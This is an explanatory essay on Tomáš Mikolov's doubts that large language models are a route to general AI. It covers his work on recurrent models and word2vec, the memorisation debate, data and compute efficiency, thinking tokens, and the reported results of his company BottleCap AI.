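# Tomáš Mikolov's doubts about large language models as a route to general AI

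## Who Tomáš Mikolov is and what he has said about language models

Tomáš Mikolov, born in Šumperk in 1982, is a Czech computer scientist who helped make neural networks the standard way of modelling language. He is best known for word2vec, a method for representing words as lists of numbers, which he and his colleagues at Google published in 2013. He moved to Facebook in 2014, returned to a research institute in Prague in 2020 and co-founded a company, BottleCap AI, in 2025. He is also well known in the Czech Republic for doubting that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a route to general AI. General AI means a system that can learn and do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks people can. He has argued that LLMs memorise more than they learn, waste data and computing power, and produce little that is new.

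### Language models and how researchers score them

A language model estimates the probability of a word, sentence or text in some context. Libovický (2024) gives this definition in the Charles University lecture *Více než jen ChatGPT* and dates the use of such models in speech recognition and machine translation to the 1990s. A speech recogniser may find several word sequences that fit the same sound, and it uses the language model to favour the one a person is more likely to have said.

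For decades the usual language model was the n-gram model, which counts how often short runs of words occur in a body of text and predicts the next word from the last few, ignoring anything further back. A neural language model replaces the counts with a neural network, a mathematical function with many numbers (parameters) that training adjusts gradually. An LLM is a very large neural language model trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems.

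Perplexity is the traditional score. Researchers take a text of N words that the model has not seen, and at each position note the probability p that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Then

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

Perplexity is the inverse of the average probability (the geometric average) that the model gave to the right word. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 1 would score 1, and one that always divided its probability evenly among 70 candidates, including the right word, would score 70. Halving the perplexity saves one bit per word, the equivalent of one yes-or-no question. Perplexity measures only prediction, so a model can have a low perplexity on a text full of falsehoods.

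### From recurrent networks to word2vec

Mikolov began his master's thesis in Brno in 2006, and one of the first things he built for it was a recurrent neural language model. A recurrent network processes one word at a time and keeps a running summary of the text, called its internal state, so in principle every earlier word can affect the next prediction. In a January 2023 interview for the Benelux AI association BNVKI, published by TU Delft, he recalled that his first version performed better than the n-gram model but worse than a simpler neural network. In the summer of 2007 he compared text generated by neural models with text from n-gram models. He said the neural text was so much more fluent that he knew at once this was the future.

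Training such networks on a lot of text was harder. Training uses gradients, numbers that indicate how each parameter should change to reduce the error, and in recurrent networks some gradients occasionally became enormous and ruined the parameters. About 90% of Mikolov's models converged on a small dataset, but only roughly 10% did on larger ones. He spent days looking for a bug in his code and eventually fixed the problem by cutting off any gradient value above a threshold, a trick he expected mathematicians to find horrible. On the Penn Treebank benchmark, which he had circulated himself after an internship at Johns Hopkins University in 2010, he reached a perplexity of about 70, roughly half that of n-gram models. He got this figure by combining several models, and he has complained that later researchers, who compared only single models, dropped it from their tables.

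Few people believed him at first. He recalled in a 2021 interview, the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Industry Leaders in Signal Processing and Machine Learning*, that scientists told him a 50% reduction in perplexity had to be a mistake, and that a local professor wrote that neural networks would never do anything useful for language. This history shows that Mikolov saw the promise of neural language models well before most of his field did. But because it also shows how badly confident experts can misjudge what such models will be able to do, it is a reason for caution about his own later doubts.

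Colleagues at Google were training whole language models to extract word vectors from them, and Mikolov estimated that 99.9% of the training time went on parameters unrelated to the vectors. For word2vec, he used a much simpler model. It could process hundreds of millions of words in a few hours on an ordinary desktop computer, he told TU Delft, and it beat an internal Google model that had taken weeks to train on many machines. The vectors also supported simple analogies between words. ICLR, then a new conference, rejected the first word2vec paper in 2013. A second paper appeared at NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the field's main conferences, which gave it a Test of Time Award ten years later. Mikolov later co-developed fastText at Facebook. Released in 2016, it builds word vectors from shorter strings of letters, so it can represent words that never occurred in its training text.

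### Before ChatGPT

By then Mikolov was already looking beyond better language models. In "A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence" (2015), he, Armand Joulin and Marco Baroni proposed teaching a machine the basics of communication step by step in a simple artificial environment. In *RRP #1*, a podcast episode recorded while Mikolov was at Facebook, Řehůřek introduced the roadmap as Mikolov's vision and pointed listeners to a shorter version, on evaluating the first steps towards "a useful general AI". Mikolov later said that in those years he was interested in learning from communication without well-defined rewards or supervision. This is a different learning problem from predicting the next word in a fixed body of text.

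In 2018 Mikolov discussed his doubts on DVTV, a Czech online interview programme. According to a summary by the blogger Tyl (2018), *Czech AI Celebrity Tomáš Mikolov on DV TV!*, he said that AI was still a long way off, that the field was perhaps doing it all wrong, and that he was waiting for an idea sufficiently different from what people were exploring. He did not believe that ant-like gradual improvement would get there. Tyl also reported that Mikolov defined AI as a computer that can communicate like a human. The summary is short and in Tyl's words, so it is weak evidence of exactly what Mikolov said. Still, the definition is awkward in hindsight, because four years later ChatGPT held conversations that many people would have accepted as meeting it.

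Some of his complaints in these years were about researchers and startups more than the technology. Another post on the same blog, Alphai's *He Taught Google to Translate*, reports that he said in a December 2018 interview with the news site iDNES that he found most scientific papers somewhat exaggerated. According to the headline of CIIRC CTU's *Czechcrunch podcast*, he said on the CzechCrunch podcast in August 2020 that some startups talk about AI just to be cool.

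Mikolov had joined CIIRC, the Czech Institute of Informatics, Robotics and Cybernetics in Prague, that year. He started a group there to develop mathematical models that evolve and grow more complex by themselves. He described evolutionary principles to the IEEE Signal Processing Society as "one possible path towards general AI". That wording presents the new programme as an alternative that might work, not as proof that language models had failed.

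The TU Delft interview came out about two months after ChatGPT, but its content belongs with this period. It never mentions ChatGPT, and nothing in it can be read as a reaction to the product. Mikolov complained of a herding culture in machine learning, of conferences filled with hundreds of modifications of the transformer (the network design behind today's LLMs), and of students having to compete with technology giants on computing power. He suspected that solving AI would require understanding emergence, the way complicated structures arise from simple rules. He also disputed the usual explanation of the deep learning boom. He thought more computing power had helped, but the decisive factor among researchers was working out how to use the algorithms correctly. He said his own early code, run on the hardware and data of the 1990s, would have beaten everything from that decade by a wide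 margin.

### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Czech media soon wanted Mikolov's opinion of it. He debated with the journalist Petr Koubský and Karolína Poliaková of the Czech Technical University in a live recording of the Studio N podcast at the Academia Film Olomouc festival, apparently in 2023. CIIRC CTU's *Studio N LIVE* lists the questions for the debate, including how intelligent AI is and whether the world was witnessing a technological breakthrough.

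He answered that last question a few months later, when Miroslav Němý interviewed him for the first 2024 issue of *Vlastní cestou* (2024), a magazine from the Czech family brewery Rodinný pivovar Bernard. The interview is in Czech, and the quotations from it here are translations.

Mikolov readily acknowledged that chatbots are useful. He said such tools had already changed the world, because hundreds of millions of people were aware of ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. He mentioned school essays, office emails, recipes and conversations about philosophy. If people enjoy talking to a chatbot, he argued, it has value, as football does, even though it sometimes makes obvious mistakes. He thought students should be free to use chatbots, and expected that within a few years new tools would help some groups of people learn much faster. But one of the uses he listed, producing "an average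 message from the whole internet", also implies a criticism close to his later complaint about novelty.

Asked whether there had been a scientific breakthrough, Mikolov compared language models to aeroplanes. The first aeroplane already had an engine, wings, a fuselage and a pilot's seat, and he said the first neural language models also had their basic parts in place. Later work improved them gradually, mainly by reducing the computation they needed. In his view, ChatGPT looked to the public like a plane that had suddenly crossed the Atlantic, but engineers who understood the principles could imagine in advance what larger models, more money and more data would do. He pointed to his own 2011 paper on strategies for training large neural language models, written on a computing budget perhaps a million times smaller than OpenAI's, and added that having more money is not the same as making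 scientific discoveries.

Mikolov called the models and principles of the day "basically identical" to those of fifteen years before. This is broadly fair, since in both periods neural networks learned by gradients to predict the next piece of text. But the comparison leaves out the transformer, which was introduced in 2017 and displaced the recurrent networks he had worked on, and the even newer methods of further training that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

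Mikolov treated general AI as a separate matter. He defined it as a system that can think independently and do everything at least as well as a person. "We don't even know how far we are from it," he said. In his view, some basic principles were still missing, and nobody knew how to build such a system.

In the metaphor, language models are an aircraft already in passenger service, and general AI is a second aircraft that has never flown. The central question in the dispute is whether the two are really separate, because people who favour scaling (adding parameters, data and computing power while leaving the basic method alone) think language models may turn into general AI. Mikolov did not name the missing principles in this interview. By his own account, scale delivered just what informed people expected of it over the past fifteen years, so he needs to explain why it should stop short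 of general AI. His arguments about memorisation, efficiency and novelty are best read as attempts to do that.

His claim that he was not surprised also calls for some caution. The 2011 paper is good evidence that he took large neural language models seriously when few others did. But he made the claim after the event, and according to the views reported from 2018, he was waiting for a different idea rather than predicting that a scaled-up version of the existing one would reach hundreds of millions of users.

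### Danger from AI

Mikolov has been consistently unworried about AI taking over, and his reasons predate ChatGPT. Brown reports in *Not Creating A.I. May Be a Bigger Threat to Humanity* that Mikolov asked a conference on human-level AI in Prague in August 2018, "What if actually not achieving A.I. is the biggest existential threat for humans?" He argued that people are bad at predicting the long-run effects of their own technology, and that AI might make them smarter. According to Tyl, Mikolov acknowledged on DVTV that year that a stronger technology brings greater risk, but still expected AI to be safer than weapons.

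In the Rodinný pivovar Bernard interview, he criticized other people's motives more sharply. He said some of those who warn about existential risk had a business plan and collected huge sums to found institutes. He recalled an appeal to stop training language models or else the world would end in six months, and said that nobody had stopped and the world was still there. He was probably referring to the open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. If so, his summary is poor, because the letter asked for a pause of at least six months and set no date for a catastrophe, so the world's survival does not refute it. The dangers he took seriously were fake news, fabricated images that discredit politicians, manipulative advertising, and an internet so full of generated material that people can no longer tell what is real. He thought people with a technical education should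 make the decisions on regulation.

The same month, Mikolov was a guest on the journalist Čestmír Strakatý's podcast. CIIRC CTU's *Tomáš Mikolov in podcast of Čestmír Strakatý* reproduces the line "AI is not a threat", which comes from Strakatý's summary of his guest. The line is blunter than Mikolov's comments to Němý, in which he said explicitly that he did not mean to dismiss every fear.

Mikolov's low expectations of language models make it easier for him to stay calm, but they are not his only reason, since in 2018 he was talking about AI that succeeds.

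### BottleCap AI: a new project or a new opinion?

In 2025 Mikolov changed direction and started BottleCap AI with the entrepreneur Jaroslav Beck. The startup tries to make language models much cheaper to train and run. By that September it was asking the wider community to help make AI radically more efficient, according to the headline above the reader comments in Lupa.cz's *Názory k článku* (2025). Sedlák reports in *Prezident udělil české státní vyznamenání dvěma známým ajťákům* that the company has since released reworked versions of models from Nvidia, Google and Alibaba, and that President Petr Pavel gave Mikolov a state medal for science and technology on 28 October 2026.

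Mikolov's dated remarks suggest that his doubts about language models as a route to general AI hardly changed, even though he started a company to improve other companies' models. In 2018 he had no faith in gradual improvement, and in January 2023 he complained about endless variations on the transformer. He described general AI as "a long way" off in 2018 and an unknown distance off in January 2024, and at both dates he thought an essential idea was missing. Over that period he came to consider the models more useful, or at least became readier to spell out their usefulness. Someone who thinks language models are valuable, overpriced and not a route to general AI has good reason to start a company that makes them cheaper. To have changed his mind, he would have to say that better or cheaper language models will themselves grow into general AI, and founding the company does not commit him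 to that.

Mikolov told the IEEE Signal Processing Society that recurrent language models and word2vec were both simplifications of more ambitious projects that had failed. His attempts at "real AI" have tended to produce useful by-products, and BottleCap AI may be another, although this is a guess about his motives.

The company gives him a commercial interest in one of his three criticisms, since he sells efficiency and benefits when customers believe that existing models are wasteful. But he was already making that criticism of his colleagues' word vectors at Google, more than a decade before he had anything to sell.

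## Does a language model learn or memorise?

Mikolov claims that LLMs memorise more than they learn, but his dated interviews only hint at what he means. In his January 2023 interview with TU Delft, he complained that typical recurrent networks have too little memory, not that language models memorise. He had hoped that complex structures would emerge inside a network's memory, but found its capacity "somewhat limited". His remark in the Bernard interview a year later about "an average message from the whole internet" is closer to the claim, although an average blends many texts rather than copying any one of them.

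The strong version of the claim is that a model stores its training text and replays it, perhaps with small changes. The weaker version is that a model learns something general but succeeds mainly on problems close to those in its training data. Mikolov's remark about an average message fits the weaker version better.

In this dispute, memorising means storing particular training examples well enough to reproduce them or close copies of them, and generalising means performing well on cases that were not in the training data. A model can do both, and it should, because facts such as the capital of Norway can't be worked out from general principles. If the strong reading is right, a model must have enough capacity to store its training text, and it should fail on any question without a near-copy in that text. If the weak reading is right, performance should decline more gradually as questions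 become less similar to the training data. The weak reading is harder to test because researchers have no agreed way to measure how similar a question is to trillions of words of text, so a sceptic can always say that a question the model answered correctly was closer to the data than it looked.

### How much a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a way to measure storage. They distinguish what a model contains about a specific dataset, which they call unintended memorisation, from what it contains about the process that produced the data, which they call generalisation. To isolate memorisation, they trained models on random sequences. Such sequences have no pattern to discover, so a model can predict them only by having stored them. The amount stored is then

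memorised bits = (bits needed to write down the data without the model) − (bits needed with the model's help)

A random sequence of S tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens takes S · log₂ V bits to write down. With a model that gives the sequence probability p, it takes only −log₂ p bits, which is zero when p is 1. The difference measures how much of the sequence the model has memorised. As Morris and colleagues enlarged the dataset, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models.

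Now take a model with 8 billion parameters that has trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. English text averages very roughly four bytes per token, so

storage: 8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes

text: 15 trillion × 4 bytes = 60 terabytes

The text is almost 17,000 times bigger than the model's storage. The model has one bit, enough to record one yes-or-no answer, for every 520 tokens, or one page of text.

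This estimate has a few problems, but none of them makes the strong reading plausible. Text compresses well, so comparing the model's capacity with raw bytes is a little unfair, but even if a compressor shrank the text to a twentieth of its size, it would still be more than 800 times too big. The largest model that Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters, so applying their figure to 8 billion is an extrapolation. The figure also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar experiment with random labels on models of six different widths, which gave only about 0.8 bits per parameter. At that rate, the 8-billion-parameter model would hold 0.8 gigabytes. The model's file size also sets an upper limit. If each parameter takes up 16 bits, the file is 16 gigabytes, and no method of storage could fit 60 terabytes of ordinary text into it.

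So an LLM cannot be a copy of its training text, but it can still contain copies of many parts of it, because 3.6 gigabytes is enough for the plain text of about 6,000 novels. Gertjan Verdickt, an investment columnist, describes a University of Florida paper, *The Memorization Problem*, on how models such as GPT-4o store past economic data. His account is second-hand, but it includes a sensible warning that a model that "forecasts" inflation for a year its training data already covers may be recalling the answer. Libovický (2023), in *Questions and answers about ChatGPT and large language models*, mentions experiments at MIT in which researchers could locate and edit some facts inside a model, but not others.

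The calculation counts much less against the weak reading. It rules out a complete copy of the text but doesn't show what the model stores instead. The storage figures would be the same if a model had compressed its data into a huge number of local patterns, each useful only for text similar to the texts it came from.

Morris and colleagues trained models on real text and found that the models memorised until their capacity was full. Unintended memorisation then fell as the models began to generalise, a shift the researchers link to "grokking", a late change from storing answers to using a general rule. This is good evidence that models learn more than their examples. But generalisation in this sense concerns the process that produced the training data, so a model could do very well at it and still fail on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

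### King, man, woman and queen

Mikolov himself produced some of the best-known evidence that language models do more than memorise. As an intern at Microsoft Research, he asked his supervisor, Geoff Zweig, which word's vector would be closest to the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman". Zweig thought the idea rather silly. Mikolov had already checked the result, and showed him on his computer that the answer was "queen".

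The test works as follows. The program takes the vectors that the network has learned and calculates

x = v(king) − v(man) + v(woman)

and compares x with the vectors of the other words in the vocabulary, usually by the cosine of the angle between them. It returns the word with the highest cosine, leaving out the words that went into the sum. Mikolov told TU Delft that without this exclusion "you would often end where you started". In other words, the nearest vector to x is often "king" itself.

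The network had only learned to predict words from other words, and nobody had given it labels for sex or rank. Why should the sum work at all? In the most common version of word2vec, the ideal solution makes the product of a word's vector and a context word's vector equal, up to a constant, to the logarithm of how much more often the two words occur together than chance would produce. Subtracting one word from another then gives, for any context word c,

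(v(king) − v(man)) · c = ln [ P(c | king) / P(c | man) ]

where P(c | king) is the probability of finding c near "king". The subtraction keeps only the differences between the company the two words keep. "Throne" is much more common near "king" than near "man", and also much more common near "queen" than near "woman". If the ratios match for most context words, then v(king) − v(man) is close to v(queen) − v(woman), and the famous sum follows. This also suggests an answer to one of the questions Mikolov raised with TU Delft, why one adds and subtracts the vectors instead of multiplying them: logarithms turn ratios into differences. Real vectors only approximate the ideal, so the sum sometimes fails.

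The network extracted this relation from the way thousands of sentences use the four words. No single sentence in the training text contains it, so this is learning in the ordinary sense. In a statement that CIIRC published after the NeurIPS award, Mikolov listed such "surprising properties of learned representations" among the reasons word2vec was groundbreaking. It would be odd for him to hold that a far larger network, trained on far more text, learns nothing similar.

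The example is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. "Queen" is already close to "king", because both words occur in texts about royalty. Once the program has removed "king" from the possible answers, "queen" might be the nearest word left even if the subtraction contributed little. A fair control would answer each analogy with the nearest neighbour of its starting word, such as "king", and count how many more the program gets right when it does the full sum. Zweig also tried plurals and past tenses, and Mikolov recalled that some ideas worked and some did not, although the results were much better than random guesses. All four words in the royal example are also common. A network trained on only a handful of uses of a word has little basis for a good vector, as someone who holds the weak reading would expect.

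### Does success stop near the data?

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzle test, gave the weak reading in a February 2024 post that Simon Willison (2024) reproduced on his blog. Chollet called LLMs "a big curve fit to a very large dataset" that work by memorising and interpolating (filling in the gaps between known points). He thought this could be tremendously useful for known tasks, but not where a system has to adapt to something new. Mikolov similarly sees chatbots as valuable products that are not general AI.

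According to Libovický, a preprint from the Chinese company Tencent found that ChatGPT translated widely used languages about as well as the best translation systems of five years earlier, but was much worse than ordinary translation software for languages with little text online. This early evidence fits the view that language models memorise, but it shows only that ChatGPT depended on its data. Any learner does better with more practice, and people are also bad at languages they have hardly encountered.

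A sharper test is to reword a question without changing the problem. A model that has stored a published question and its answer should do better on the original than on a rewording. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports a large study of this kind on six benchmarks, including GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). For each benchmark, 18 to 21 models answered the same 106 to 902 questions, each in at least five wordings, with a median of seven to ten.

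This design separates how many questions a model can solve from how reliably it solves them. Suppose one model answers every question correctly in half the wordings, and another answers half the questions correctly in every wording. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but the first can solve every question and often fails when the wording changes, whereas the second cannot solve half of them. The study therefore also estimates the share of questions that a model can get right in at least one wording. Heavy dependence on phrasing would give some support to the weak reading. However, the method cannot detect memorisation if a model has stored the solution to a problem and not just its text, because the model will then pass in any wording. Most of the models also answered without the extended reasoning that today's strongest systems use.

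A poor score across wordings would not prove memorisation either. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering each wording correctly will get all five right only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77), so occasional random errors could look like dependence on phrasing. A model that gets the original right every time and the rewordings wrong would be clearer evidence of memorisation.

The translation result supports a modest version of the weak reading, that models do better on familiar material. It does not support the stronger version, that they fail outside their training data. Anyone who holds that version also has to explain AI proofs of problems that had been open for decades.

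### Why prediction might force a model to learn

Many researchers think training has the opposite effect to the one the strong reading claims. A model with one bit of storage per page cannot reduce its errors much by copying. To predict better, it has to find regularities that hold across many pages, because a rule that covers a million sentences takes up less room than the sentences do. Grammar is one such regularity, and the rules of arithmetic are another if the text contains enough sums.

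Mikolov is well placed to appreciate this argument because he came to language models through data compression. He told TU Delft that his most important influence at the very beginning was Matt Mahoney, whose PAQ compression programs he described as "basically neural language models". A compressor that gives a word probability p can store it in about −log₂ p bits, so a better predictor makes a smaller file. From this point of view, predicting text and discovering its structure are nearly the same activity.

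But training reinforces any regularity that lowers the error on the training text, and sometimes that is a shortcut. A rough rule that works for nearly all the sums on the internet may be easier to learn than a correct method that only helps with very long numbers. The compression argument is therefore very strong against the idea that models replay their training text, but much weaker against the idea that they struggle far from their data.

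Libovický collected other replies in 2023, when he explained why much of the expert community at least partially disagreed with the linguist Emily Bender. Bender argues that meaning depends on a speaker's intention, which a language model lacks, so the model can only parrot its training data in different variations. Some experts reject that definition of meaning. Others point to experiments in which models partly showed properties they could not have if Bender were right. Another objection is that ChatGPT does more than imitate text, because its makers also trained it to win approval from human raters. Raters may approve of a recited answer as readily as a reasoned one, though, which weakens this objection.

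Libovický does not mention Mikolov and was not answering him. Mikolov did discuss language models in public with Rich Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning, at a Prague event in 2024. The announcement, *Tomáš Mikolov in a conversation with Rich Sutton* (2024), includes the question of whether deep learning and LLMs are a good path. But Sutton is unlikely to defend next-token prediction, because his field studies learning from reward.

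Sanjeev Arora, a computer scientist at Princeton, makes the claim most relevant to the weak reading. He too was talking about LLMs in general and not replying to Mikolov by name. According to Princeton University's summary of his talk (2025), models "learn to combine abstract skills in new ways". As a rough calculation, there are about 8 trillion ways to choose five skills from 1,000. Even if every hundred tokens in a 15-trillion-token training set displayed a different set of five, the text would cover less than 2% of the possibilities. A model that can handle an arbitrary set of five must therefore handle combinations it has never seen. Someone who holds the weak reading can reply that each skill was familiar, so the problem was still near the data. The disagreement is then partly about what counts as near, and the useful question is how far recombining familiar skills can take a system.

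## How much data and computing power learning should take

Mikolov's second complaint is that language models need too much data and computing power to learn what they do. He tends to make it in passing, but the argument has three premises: people learn language from far less text than LLMs do, a method that needs so much more is missing something, and adding computing power will not supply what is missing. The conclusion is that LLMs are not a route to general AI. His company, BottleCap AI, states the third premise bluntly in *We raised $7.5M seed round*, writing that adding compute works "until it doesn't", after which costs explode and "true reasoning barely improves".

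People making this argument tend to conflate three things: data efficiency, or how little training data a system needs to reach a given level of skill; the computation used to train the model; and the computation used to produce each answer. A developer can train a small model on far more text than usual, which uses data inefficiently but produces a model that needs little computation to run. A model that reasons at length before it answers uses more computation per answer but needs no extra training text.

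### A child and a training run

BabyLM, a research competition in training language models on small amounts of text, takes 100 million words as roughly what a child may hear by the early teens. That is about 21,000 words a day for 13 years. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so a training run of 15 trillion tokens covers about 11 trillion words:

11 trillion words ÷ 100 million words ≈ 110,000

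At the child's pace, hearing the model's training text would take almost 1.5 million years.

The first premise is therefore true, but the ratio exaggerates the gap. The child also learns by seeing, touching, moving and talking with people. The model also gains some knowledge of tax law, organic chemistry and dozens of languages, which no 13-year-old has. A fairer comparison would count only the text a network needs to reach a 13-year-old's English, which is surely a small part of 15 trillion tokens.

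None of this concerns computing power, for which there is a simple rule:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the network multiplies by each parameter and adds up the results, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out the gradients takes about four more. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens,

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

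Using the model takes only the first two operations, which add up to about 16 billion per token. It would have to process 45 trillion tokens before its use had taken as much computation as its training. A billion people who each got 1,000 tokens a day would reach that total in 45 days.

A 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy judged that 10¹⁵ operations per second would probably be enough to match a human brain. At that rate, a child's brain would perform about 4 × 10²³ operations in thirteen years (about 410 million seconds), which is close to the figure for the model. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction, so the close match is partly luck. Still, the comparison with children is evidence only that learning can take little text, since nobody has shown that children learn with little computation.

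### From "inefficient" to "not a route"

The usual reply to the second premise is that evolution did part of a child's learning. A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, whereas a language model starts from random numbers. On this view, training an LLM has to do the work of both evolution and childhood, so it is unfair to compare it with childhood alone.

Evolution can have passed on only a limited amount of information. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. That is too little to hold a large store of knowledge, but it can hold a good way of learning and some useful expectations about the world. Appealing to evolution therefore partly concedes Mikolov's point, because he thinks a good way of learning is what is missing. The remaining disagreement is over whether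 researchers have to discover one or whether enough training can produce a substitute.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of Mikolov's co-authors on the second word2vec paper, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He accepted that evolution may explain why people are so good at seeing and moving, but found it a poor explanation for their ability in mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He also doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. His view is strong support for Mikolov because he did as much as anybody to make scaling work. It is still an expert's judgement rather than a measurement, and Sutskever too runs a company, Safe Superintelligence, whose appeal depends on new ideas mattering more than scale.

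Even if the first two premises are right, an inefficient method can still lead to general AI. Mikolov's own comparison with aeroplanes illustrates this, since an airliner burns far more energy than a migrating bird but still crosses the Atlantic. If a company can pay for 7.2 × 10²³ operations, the resulting model is no less capable for having used a hundred times as many as a better method would have needed.

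Inefficient learning becomes a barrier when it exhausts a resource, such as money or the limited supply of human writing. A more serious problem is that some skills have hardly any data to begin with, such as the habits of a particular workplace or a technique that a laboratory invented last month. General AI has to be able to learn these skills, so a system that always needed 100,000 times as many examples as a person would by definition not be general AI, however large its budget.

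But the 110,000 figure measures how much text a network needs when it starts from nothing, so it does not show that LLMs are such systems. For a new job, the relevant measure is how many examples an already trained model needs, and a trained model can often pick up a pattern from a few examples in its instructions. LLMs' inefficiency in training therefore does not by itself show that they are not a route to general AI. A narrower objection is still open, that trained models are too slow to learn unfamiliar things from experience. Sutskever's remarks are about something close to that.

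### Equal machines

Mikolov told TU Delft that students competing with technology giants are like Olympic runners racing people on bicycles. The students may have better ideas, he said, but reviewers reject their papers because the results do not beat the best on some large benchmark. He proposed limiting computation on certain benchmark tracks, where researchers would submit code that can train a model in a fixed number of hours on a standard machine. He credited Matt Mahoney with having already considered such limits in his compression challenge, and conceded that rich groups could still use their computers beforehand to search for the best settings.

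Such a time limit would reward methods that train quickly rather than methods that learn from little text. A method that learned as much as a child from 100 million words, but took months of computation, would lose. BabyLM rewards that method because it limits the number of words. Research under time limits would also have missed one of the main discoveries of the past decade, that some simple methods become much more useful when they are made much bigger. But Mikolov wanted limits only in some tracks, so the large experiments could have continued elsewhere.

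### Thinking tokens

His work with David Herel of the Czech Technical University, now a senior scientist at BottleCap AI, concerns the computing power needed to run a model. *Thinking Tokens for Language Modeling* (Herel and Mikolov, 2024) opens with the problem of multiplying 56 by 37. Language models often get such calculations wrong, which the two researchers attribute to the models' reliance on "large training sets and great memorization capability". But people can't answer at once either. Herel and Mikolov proposed inserting a special blank token after a word to give the network an extra round of calculation before it predicts the next one. Eventually, the model itself would determine when it needed more time.

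They tried this on a small recurrent network with a single layer, adding one blank token after every word. Overall, the predictions did not improve. Perplexity went from 68.2 to 68.4 on the Penn Treebank and from 76.8 to 82.4 on a set of Wikipedia articles, and stayed at 19.8 on mathematics questions. With three blank tokens per word, perplexity on the mathematics questions rose to 24.4, perhaps because the network retained less of the text before the blanks.

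Herel and Mikolov said that lower perplexity was not the main goal, and pointed to individual sentences that had improved, which they found by looking for the biggest differences. Their leading example is "What is the remainder when 8922293 is divided by 263? 18", whose perplexity fell from 16.8 to 13.1. But their word-by-word figures undermine this example, because the probability of the right answer, 18, fell slightly, from 2.0% to 1.9%. Most of the gain came from the word "remainder", whose probability rose from 6% to 39%. The network had not yet seen either number at that point, so the extra token could not have been helping it do arithmetic there.

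Herel then helped test the idea on newer models. In *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, Vennam, Valente and colleagues (2024) compared it with chain of thought, in which a model learns to write out its intermediate steps. On two-digit multiplication, a small model similar to GPT-2 scored 0% without help, 7% with thinking tokens and 92% with written steps. On the GSM8K school mathematics problems, a model with a billion parameters scored 6.3% without help, 4.5% with thinking tokens and 18.7% with written steps. Vennam and colleagues attribute the weak results of thinking tokens to using the same token everywhere. The token has to serve a different purpose in each sentence, so the training signals largely cancel out.

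The paper's underlying idea has fared much better than its method. Today's reasoning models do spend extra calculation on hard problems, by writing long chains of steps. Their success counts against the third premise, and against BottleCap AI's claim that reasoning barely improves, because extra computing power has produced better answers in these models.

The term "thinking tokens" has since changed its meaning. BottleCap AI uses it for all the text that a model writes while it reasons. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) uses it only for words such as "wait" and "hmm", and finds that in mathematics these words can lead a model to keep checking its work unnecessarily. If so, customers are paying for some reasoning that they don't need.

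### BottleCap AI and the hundredfold aim

On 13 May 2025, a month after it started, BottleCap AI announced that it wanted to make the most prominent models 100 times more efficient. It said it had already built an algorithm that cut the cost of training LLMs by up to 50%. It later raised $7.5 million in a seed round led by the investment firm 20VC. Startup Intros (2026), an investor database, dates the round to 29 January 2026. The company introduced Pulse, an iPhone news app that runs on its own model, CAP1, alongside the funding news.

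A hundredfold gain sounds less extraordinary next to the field's ordinary pace. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given performance in language modelling had been halving about every 8 months. At that rate,

log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 halvings

6.64 × 8 months ≈ 53 months ≈ 4.4 years

Counting from April 2025, the field as a whole would reach a hundredfold gain around September 2029, even without BottleCap AI's work. That date is a loose estimate because Epoch AI's range for the halving time was about 5 to 14 months, so the gain could take anywhere from under 3 years to nearly 8. BottleCap AI set no deadline and did not specify whether it meant training or use, so nobody can yet say whether it is ahead of the field.

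By the same measure, halving training costs equals eight months of ordinary progress, which would be impressive for one month's work. But the announcement gave 50% as a maximum and included no measurements. Such savings also don't always multiply, since two improvements may remove the same waste.

The company has published much better evidence on the computing power needed to run a model. ThinkingCap, released in the summer of 2026, is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 model with 27 billion parameters. According to Opper's *ThinkingCap Qwen3.6 27B*, an entry in a directory of models, BottleCap AI trained it further with a reward for reaching the right answer efficiently. In its model card, also titled *ThinkingCap Qwen3.6 27B*, which lists Mikolov and Herel among the authors, BottleCap AI advertises 50% fewer thinking tokens on average. The average across all 19 of its main tests is about the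 same. The saving was 57.7% on the seven tests that resemble the training problems and 45.8% on the other twelve, which are a fairer measure.

Average accuracy on those twelve fell from 81.5% to 80.7%. The largest percentage reduction in reasoning length was on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, where the average fell 69%, from 10,777 tokens to 3,351, and accuracy fell from 85.5% to 83.8%. On HMMT, a mathematics competition, the average length fell only 30%, from 39,277 tokens to 27,388, so more of the long reasoning was probably necessary there.

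The loss of accuracy is small but may be underestimated. Scores fell on eight tests, stayed level on two and rose on two. Most of the changes are within the margin of error, but the largest rise, from 80.7% to 84.3% on the programming test LiveCodeBench, may have little to do with better reasoning. Each test limits how much a model can write, and a model that reaches the limit while still reasoning gives no answer. Across the twelve tests, this happened to the original Qwen 2.9% of the time and to ThinkingCap 0.4% of the time. Without LiveCodeBench, the average loss is about 1.1 points, which is still a worthwhile trade for many users.

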